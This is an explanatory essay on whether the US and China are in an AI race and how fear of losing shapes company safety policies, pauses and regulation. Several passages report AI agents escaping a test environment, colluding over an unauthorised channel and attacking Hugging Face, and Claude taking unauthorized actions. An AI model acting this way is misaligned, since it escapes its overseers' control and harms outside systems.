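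Chinese developers that pursue AGI may not be so exceptional. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and the developer Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* lists speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, all among the country's most important developers. But the speakers did not seem to expect to win. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Executives at the summit blamed the gap on export controls and a shortage of compute, which forced them to concentrate on current projects.

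Chinese developers release a new model every few months, which could be a sign of a race to superintelligence or of ordinary competition for customers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke, and DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated. Schaefer expects commercial pressure to affect openness too, because bigger models cost more to train and Chinese developers will be increasingly tempted to keep them closed and charge for them.

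The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) therefore makes a good case about China's government but a weaker one about some Chinese companies. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), researcher Kyle Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously without organising their policy around a single breakthrough. His fellow guest David Edelman, a former White House official, thinks politicians in both countries use the idea of a race for their own purposes, but that it is more deeply embedded in China's politics and economy than in America's. China may well be in a race, then, but one for industrial strength, where coming second would be a disappointment rather than a decisive defeat.

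### How China answered the call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the leading AI laboratories to slow down. He also asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that he wanted democracies to slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed. Chinese officials responded mainly to the parts about China.

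The Foreign Ministry's response was the mildest. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry was treating an executive's personal blog post as White House policy. In fact, President Trump attacked calls for a slowdown that same Monday, describing them as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

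The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was more worried about what American AI could do to China. In an article published the day after Amodei's, he warned that some countries could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. He also called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting. Of the official responses, his comes closest to the language of American advocates of racing, though he heads a security service, whose job is to look for threats.

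State media made the accusation of containment most fully. An editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the same newspaper, quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would slow down because each wanted the others to do so. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) attributed the campaign to a wish to keep control of the market. China Daily, another state newspaper, was more open to agreement, though it wrote that the campaign was meant to "blunt China's AI advance". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reported that China Daily urged the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

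The accusation is partly right. Amodei openly wanted to hold Chinese developers back, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with them. But Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, and a person can fear both a rival and the technology. The accusation also predates the debate about slowing down. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Foreign Ministry was already denouncing the "suppression" of China's AI industry over American warnings about Huawei chips. The proposal to slow down included more chip controls, which Chinese officials had opposed for years.

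Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, asked what cooperation would look like in practice if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to compute. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Chinese AI experts rejected the American executives' calls to slow frontier development and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures and global cooperation.

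### The German bomb

American leaders have twice sped up work on a weapon because they misjudged a rival. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) describes both cases, drawing mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and on *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg's book about his years as a nuclear planner.

German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would turn the discovery into a bomb. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and it took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. Many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project were Jewish refugees from Europe who found even a temporary German monopoly intolerable.

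Germany decided against a comparable effort in June 1942. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Raw materials and workers were also scarce, according to Belfield, who draws on the economic historian Adam Tooze. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller had a similar worry on the American side.

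Roosevelt made his decision eight months before Germany made its own, so he was not ignoring evidence that there was no race. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin. It is harder to explain why they continued. In the autumn of 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British associate that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. By Ellsberg's account, he was the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

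Secrecy alone can't explain why the others stayed. One of Belfield's readers points out that Rotblat's information was available to other scientists at Los Alamos, where they designed the bomb. By then they had worked on the project for years, and the United States was still at war with Japan. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender, but the petition never reached him.

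Belfield suggests that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and wonders whether international control would have been easier after Stalin's death in 1953. Nobody can test either idea. But the Manhattan Project did help the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies inside the project enabled it to catch up in four years.

### The missile gap

The missile gap was closer to today's fear of a decisive advantage. In 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, possibly as early as 1959. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Without the bombers, the United States could not have retaliated, so Soviet leaders could have attacked or forced concessions by threatening to attack.

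A secret American intelligence estimate showed in 1961 that the fear was mistaken. The Soviet Union had only four missiles. To Ellsberg, it mattered more that the Soviet government could have built many more in those years, when a disarming strike was briefly possible, and had chosen not to. He concluded that he had been wrong about Soviet aims as well as the number of missiles.

The American build-up continued anyway. Few people could see the new estimate, because officials classified it above Top Secret. The army and the navy had doubted the gap for years but had been sidelined. John F. Kennedy had also used the story of a gap against the Republicans, and Belfield finds it unclear whether he believed it. Belfield adds that armed services and their suppliers generally have an incentive to exaggerate threats, since threats bring in money.

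Announcing the truth may also have done harm. In October 1961, four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Germany, the American official Roswell Gilpatric gave a speech that let Moscow know Washington had seen through its bluff. Belfield thinks that Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

### When the fear was right

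Two memorable mistakes don't show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. When readers raised this objection, Belfield agreed that he was offering cautionary tales and not a survey. American officials also underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to need a decade to build its first atomic bomb. The rivalry over the hydrogen bomb was real too, because the Soviet Union tested a design comparable to the American one within three years.

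Biological weapons are the best counterexample. President Nixon announced the end of the American programme in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anyone in Washington who suspected cheating was right, and American restraint had not led the Soviet Union to give up its own programme.

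Yet Soviet leaders cheated on the treaty at least partly because they thought the United States was ahead in genetics and would cheat too. The United States had in fact disarmed, but Moscow did not believe it. The case supports both sides of the argument about AI: a rival may break its word, and a country's restraint does little good if the rival can't verify it.

Belfield suggests that a rival may have begun a sprint if its leading researchers stop publishing, its compute moves or changes use, or its government spending jumps. China's main developers still release weights and technical reports, which suggests that they are not hiding a sprint, although a secret state project would not show up in what they publish. Spending is a poor guide because much of companies' AI spending pays for serving customers, which they would do without any race. Belfield's example of a sprint costs 0.4% of American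 GDP, or about $84 billion a year, and by Goldman Sachs's forecasts, technology companies in each country would spend more than that on AI infrastructure in 2026.

### How talk of a race can create a rival

An American official who says that the winner in AI will dominate the world also tells Beijing what an American victory would mean. Some Chinese commentators have understood this. In *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from the translation newsletter ChinAI, an essay by Ruixiang Li of Xiamen University argues that American AI can no longer hide its ultimate ambition and that China should treat this as a wake-up call. Li wants China to keep private AI companies from overriding the public interest, which is different from calling on it to build superintelligence first.

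Policies based on the race affect China more directly than speeches do. Chan says in the Brookings discussion that export controls are slowing Chinese laboratories for now, but have given Beijing a strong incentive to build a self-sufficient chip industry. American officials can then cite that industry as proof of China's determination. The controls strengthened an existing aim, since Xi was already calling for control over key technologies in 2018. But American actions and Chinese grievances go back almost as far. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, dates the American campaign to contain China's technology industries to the restrictions on Huawei during Trump's first term.

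A large American lead, which Washington regards as a safety margin, could also frighten Beijing into acting. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became lasting. The danger arises only if Chinese leaders believe AI can give a country a decisive advantage. They have shown few signs of believing this, though Americans who keep making the argument may eventually persuade them.

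Even an argument for restraint can have this effect. Another of Belfield's readers writes that Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme because Western writers were warning about germ warfare and calling for a ban, which led Japanese officials to assume that the West already had such weapons.

People who are sure of a rival's intentions also have trouble learning that they are wrong. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses Anthropic of refusing to consider evidence against its view of China. Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise America at any time is similarly hard to prove wrong. Chinese commentators make a similar mistake. Qi, for example, presents Amodei's call to slow down and Washington's refusal to do so as two versions of one plan to contain China, a reading under which no American statement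 about the speed of AI could count as restraint.

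## Have AI companies been willing to slow down?

The record of 2026 is mixed, although the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no AI company would slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training for weeks, and Anthropic postponed the start of its next model. But the delays were short, and each company decided alone when to resume. Anthropic also withdrew an older promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models, citing competition as a reason.

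### What a company loses by waiting

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude. Amodei held it back for more safety testing, partly because he didn't want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

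Lost sales also leave a company with less money for compute. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, or about a third every month. A company growing that fast loses a lot of revenue if even a few large customers leave because of a delay.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post. The company raised $81 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November 2026, so it now has public shareholders who can sell if they think it is falling behind.

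Caution can help a company hire. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. But he also thinks a leading company has more power to raise standards across the industry, and managers who believe this may come to see staying ahead as part of their duty.

Ordinary competition would produce all these pressures even if nobody expected a decisive advantage. Amodei expresses the fear of coming second more directly when he opposes a complete stop because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Someone who thinks this can accept a delay only if it is shorter than the current lead.

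### Has competition cut safety testing short?

The public evidence that competition has shortened particular safety tests is weak. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. This account is secondhand, and a shorter review isn't necessarily worse, since OpenAI was also automating some of its tests. The reports are suggestive, but they don't show that OpenAI shortened its reviews because it feared a rival.

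There is better documentation of companies loosening rules shortly before those rules would have applied to a new model. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 under the third level without the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had promised for the fourth. Anthropic had dropped the promise that March, saying that it added needless complexity. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on such theft. The timing looks bad, but there is no mention of a competitor in this record.

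The clearest case came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. According to Firstpost, the company itself attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

AI companies have sometimes been willing to hold back a launch over safety concerns. Days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic's safety team worried that the model might give dangerous instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told staff to take the time they needed, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The model turned out to be less risky than they had feared. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the launch of the successor to its Astra model on the eve of its developer conference because the new model had done worse in safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite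 até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports this, citing the Wall Street Journal.

Companies have good reason to publicise their delays but not their hurried tests, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are.

### What the companies' rules say about competitors

Frontier developers publish voluntary safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each capability calls for. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks all mention other developers, but with different consequences.

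Google DeepMind goes the least far. Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem", because one company's protections do much less good if others leave their models exposed. The April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps a passage from September 2025 saying that some safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The passage gives a reason why Google DeepMind might one day do less, but no rule for when it would. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April version, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

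In April 2025, OpenAI added an explicit clause to its *Preparedness Framework* stating that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

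Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. Public acknowledgement is a useful condition because it lets outsiders object. The last two conditions are weaker than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous system, a company can argue that a second one adds little to the total risk, and several companies could make the same argument in turn. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, OpenAI could also weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer.

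OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model as critical for the first time. The model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards.

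Anthropic changed its rules the most. Its 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The third version, in February 2026, removed this commitment. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the reasoning at more length. If one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes three promises that depend on competitors:

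| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
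| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of the three covers a close race with a careless rival, when the fear of losing is strongest. In that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. The promise for a company in the lead may also seldom apply, because leads among American developers have been short. The pattern resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues in which everyone's capability is public and the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead.

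The promises may matter soon. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers, or that helps double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace is the warning line, and METR thinks Anthropic's July models may already have crossed it.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections, though its writers' initial reaction was rather negative. Anthropic also added published risk reports, and it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Many outsiders still thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz sums up their worry: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic's argument about a lone careful developer is sound within its limits. But the company gave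 up the promise before anyone had tested it, since it admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

### From the 2023 letter to "pacing"

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark heads, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company the same year. By March 2024, Anthropic was selling Claude 3, which outperformed GPT-4 by some measures.

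In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in any serious way, and he compares studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers so much that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but it is less persuasive about laws and institutions, which governments could have started to build in 2023 without better models to study.

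Anthropic returned to the idea in a June 2026 paper, which argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause dangerous work. It wanted a coordinated slowdown and did not offer to pause alone. Four days after the paper, it released Claude Fable 5, according to The Next Web's timeline of that month.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. METR later found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop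 the technical and governance tools needed for deliberate pacing.

The signatories had more power over AI development than most of those who signed in 2023. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, name Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory among them. They also asked for less, seeking the ability to slow down later rather than a slowdown now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this a strength because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, though signing it didn't commit any company to do anything. Google gave Bloomberg a general statement about safety, and Meta declined to comment to CNN, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

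Within weeks, two companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Its new monitoring also increases its compute use by about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks after security incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning. But Axios observed in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that neither company was stopping.

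These pauses followed embarrassing accidents, so they don't show that either company would slow down over a danger that had not yet appeared.

### Amodei's September plan

Pachocki published an essay on 6 September calling for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns until laboratories had common safety standards. Amodei published his own essay on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

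Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek an arrangement with China. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He also wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead, so companies would have to slow down but would not have to give up their positions relative to one another.

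Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support soon afterwards, and Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. The US and Chinese governments both rejected the call, which led Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, to describe the industry as fearful and the governments as fearless.

Only the promise about evaluators took effect quickly, and it proved hard to keep in full. Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories are letting evaluators in but withholding some of what an employee would see, to protect trade secrets.

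### Limits by agreement or by law

By November, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted common limits but disagreed about who should set them. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree to stay below a shared capability limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

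Pachocki suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how poorly a model predicts the next token in a text, on average. Lower is better, and a perplexity of two is equivalent to guessing between two equally likely tokens. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. He expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

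Perplexity would be hard to turn into a rule. Laboratories test on different data, so their numbers aren't comparable, and outsiders can't check results produced by a company's private code. A developer can also make a model much more capable through later training without changing the perplexity recorded earlier.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. They also reject a race that only one company wins. According to the essay, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories were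 following comparable standards.

This is the trust problem in a stag hunt, and the essay doesn't solve it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Amodei published his sequel a few hours earlier the same day and argued that the state should make the decision. He wants a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and power to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without better safeguards. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep each new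 model from immediately speeding up work on the next.

### Six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic itself has adopted a weaker version of the rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable, except for safety and security work. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 only 48 days apart, so a two-week wait leaves most of a development cycle unaffected, while a two-month wait could take up most of it. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

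Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, which would make it different from the summer's pauses. The delay freed staff for security work, and Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

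WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but the delay shrinks the lead by that much only if rivals keep working at full speed and the extra security work doesn't save Anthropic time later.

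Rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The companies had already finished training these models, so the releases don't show how fast either was working on its next one. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before the stock market listing.

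### Costly restraint or good publicity?

In Anthropic's favour, its delays have sometimes hurt its competitive position. It held back the first Claude, and later held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei estimates that with Mythos, Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, but customers could see that Anthropic had a model it wasn't selling them. Anthropic survived both decisions and became one of the two leading developers, so a company can evidently wait for months without losing everything. That is some evidence against the strongest form of the belief in decisive advantage, at least for companies and at the pace of progress so far.

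Investors also seem to have taken the latest delay calmly. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Anthropic also joined a major stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay.

The blog Tech Trenches draws the opposite conclusion from the same price, that investors didn't consider a six-week delay a cost. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the delay was presented as leadership on safety. The blog's author accepts that something was delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training begins, so they can't confirm the delay's length or check the 14-day rule.

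It is also unclear what Anthropic wants from Congress. A draft bill it had been promoting leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed much stricter rules. He may have changed his mind, but the stricter proposal has no bill text or sponsor yet.

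Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks he puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worries, because he was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which already does most of what it wants others to do. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can be independent. Bank supervisors have legal authority, while evaluators at an AI company would be there by invitation, earn far less than the people they were watching, and might hope for a job there. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, objects to the November plan on related grounds, arguing that rules only rich laboratories can afford would protect the companies already in the lead.

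A policy can help the company that proposes it and still reduce risk, so a company's self-interest doesn't determine whether these rules are good. Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is also weaker now, because in November Amodei asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

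### The race to the top

Amodei's case for competing at all depends on what he calls a "race to the top". He means that a successful company can make good practices attractive to its rivals, not that it should build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

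There is some evidence that AI companies follow each other's safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators just after Anthropic had. But these steps are a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay, and a framework is easy to revise. Other companies could also copy Anthropic's decision to withdraw its pause commitment, which would weaken restraint.

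Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has to race to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its example encourages rivals to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low to justify the faster race. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. If so, Anthropic could set an example from second place and put less pressure on everyone else to hurry.

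### Why rivals can't simply agree

Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all want to go more slowly, they may not be able to arrange it among themselves. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. One obstacle is the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law that forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among competitors to hold back better products looks a lot like a cartel's promise to limit output.

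Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior work and endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A court might be more willing to allow a shared testing standard than an agreement not to train new models before a certain date, but companies can't be sure of that in advance, and losing in court could be very expensive.

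Antitrust law helps explain why AI companies have shown restraint in some ways and not others. A company may delay its own model, publish its measurements and promise to match other companies' safeguards. Competitors may also generally lobby together for legislation. They take a much greater legal risk if they promise one another to wait, although that is the promise each would most like from the others. If Congress required a waiting period, every developer under its jurisdiction would have to observe it, and none would need an agreement with a rival.

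## How has the fear of losing to China affected AI regulation?

Congress could make every American AI developer wait, but the officials who would have to agree have mostly asked whether the country can risk falling behind China. A government that expects the leader in AI to dominate everyone else can hold its rival back or remove limits on its own companies, and the United States has done both since 2022.

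If chip controls widen the American lead, they also leave more time for safety rules at home. Amodei makes this argument, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that tighter controls could widen the lead over the next three to five years. The Trump administration, by contrast, has treated such rules as a risk to that lead.

### Chips

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had explained the thinking in a speech three weeks earlier. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Someone could support that goal because they expect leads in AI to compound, or only because they worry about China's weapons and surveillance, which were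 the official grounds for the controls.

The Commerce Department tightened the controls in 2023, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and again in 2024. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share of the revenue. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres closed off another source of chips.

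Like companies' sales to China, this deal is hard to reconcile with a belief in decisive advantage. Officials still argued that the sales would help America win the race. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that weaker American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That makes sense if winning means, as Sacks said, that the world runs on American chips and models, but the sales help China if winning means domination.

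Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee in September 2026 that keeping advanced chips from other countries was "very important", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. At the same hearing, he described six months of work on a framework to speed up American AI while keeping it safe. On who leads in AI, he said it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this".

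### The AI Action Plan

Trump began removing domestic limits on AI in his first week back in office. His January 2025 order, which Counsel Stack reproduces, revoked earlier AI policies that he considered barriers to innovation. The order set a national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

The AI Action Plan followed in July. CIO Dive, a trade publication, counted more than 90 federal measures in it. They included faster permits for data centres, more military use of AI, support for open models and the removal of regulations that the White House thought were slowing companies down. The plan's preamble quotes Trump on the need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* also describes "a race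 to achieve global dominance".

These phrases sound like Bostrom's, but they refer to a smaller advantage. On its AI website, the White House says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will be able to set worldwide standards and will gain wealth and security. Leading exporters have had such benefits before without ruling other countries.

Parts of the plan also served other aims. A critic quoted in Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025) called the plan a "Silicon Valley wishlist". On the day he launched it, Trump also banned federal agencies from buying AI with a "partisan bias", which has more to do with American politics than with China.

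### State laws

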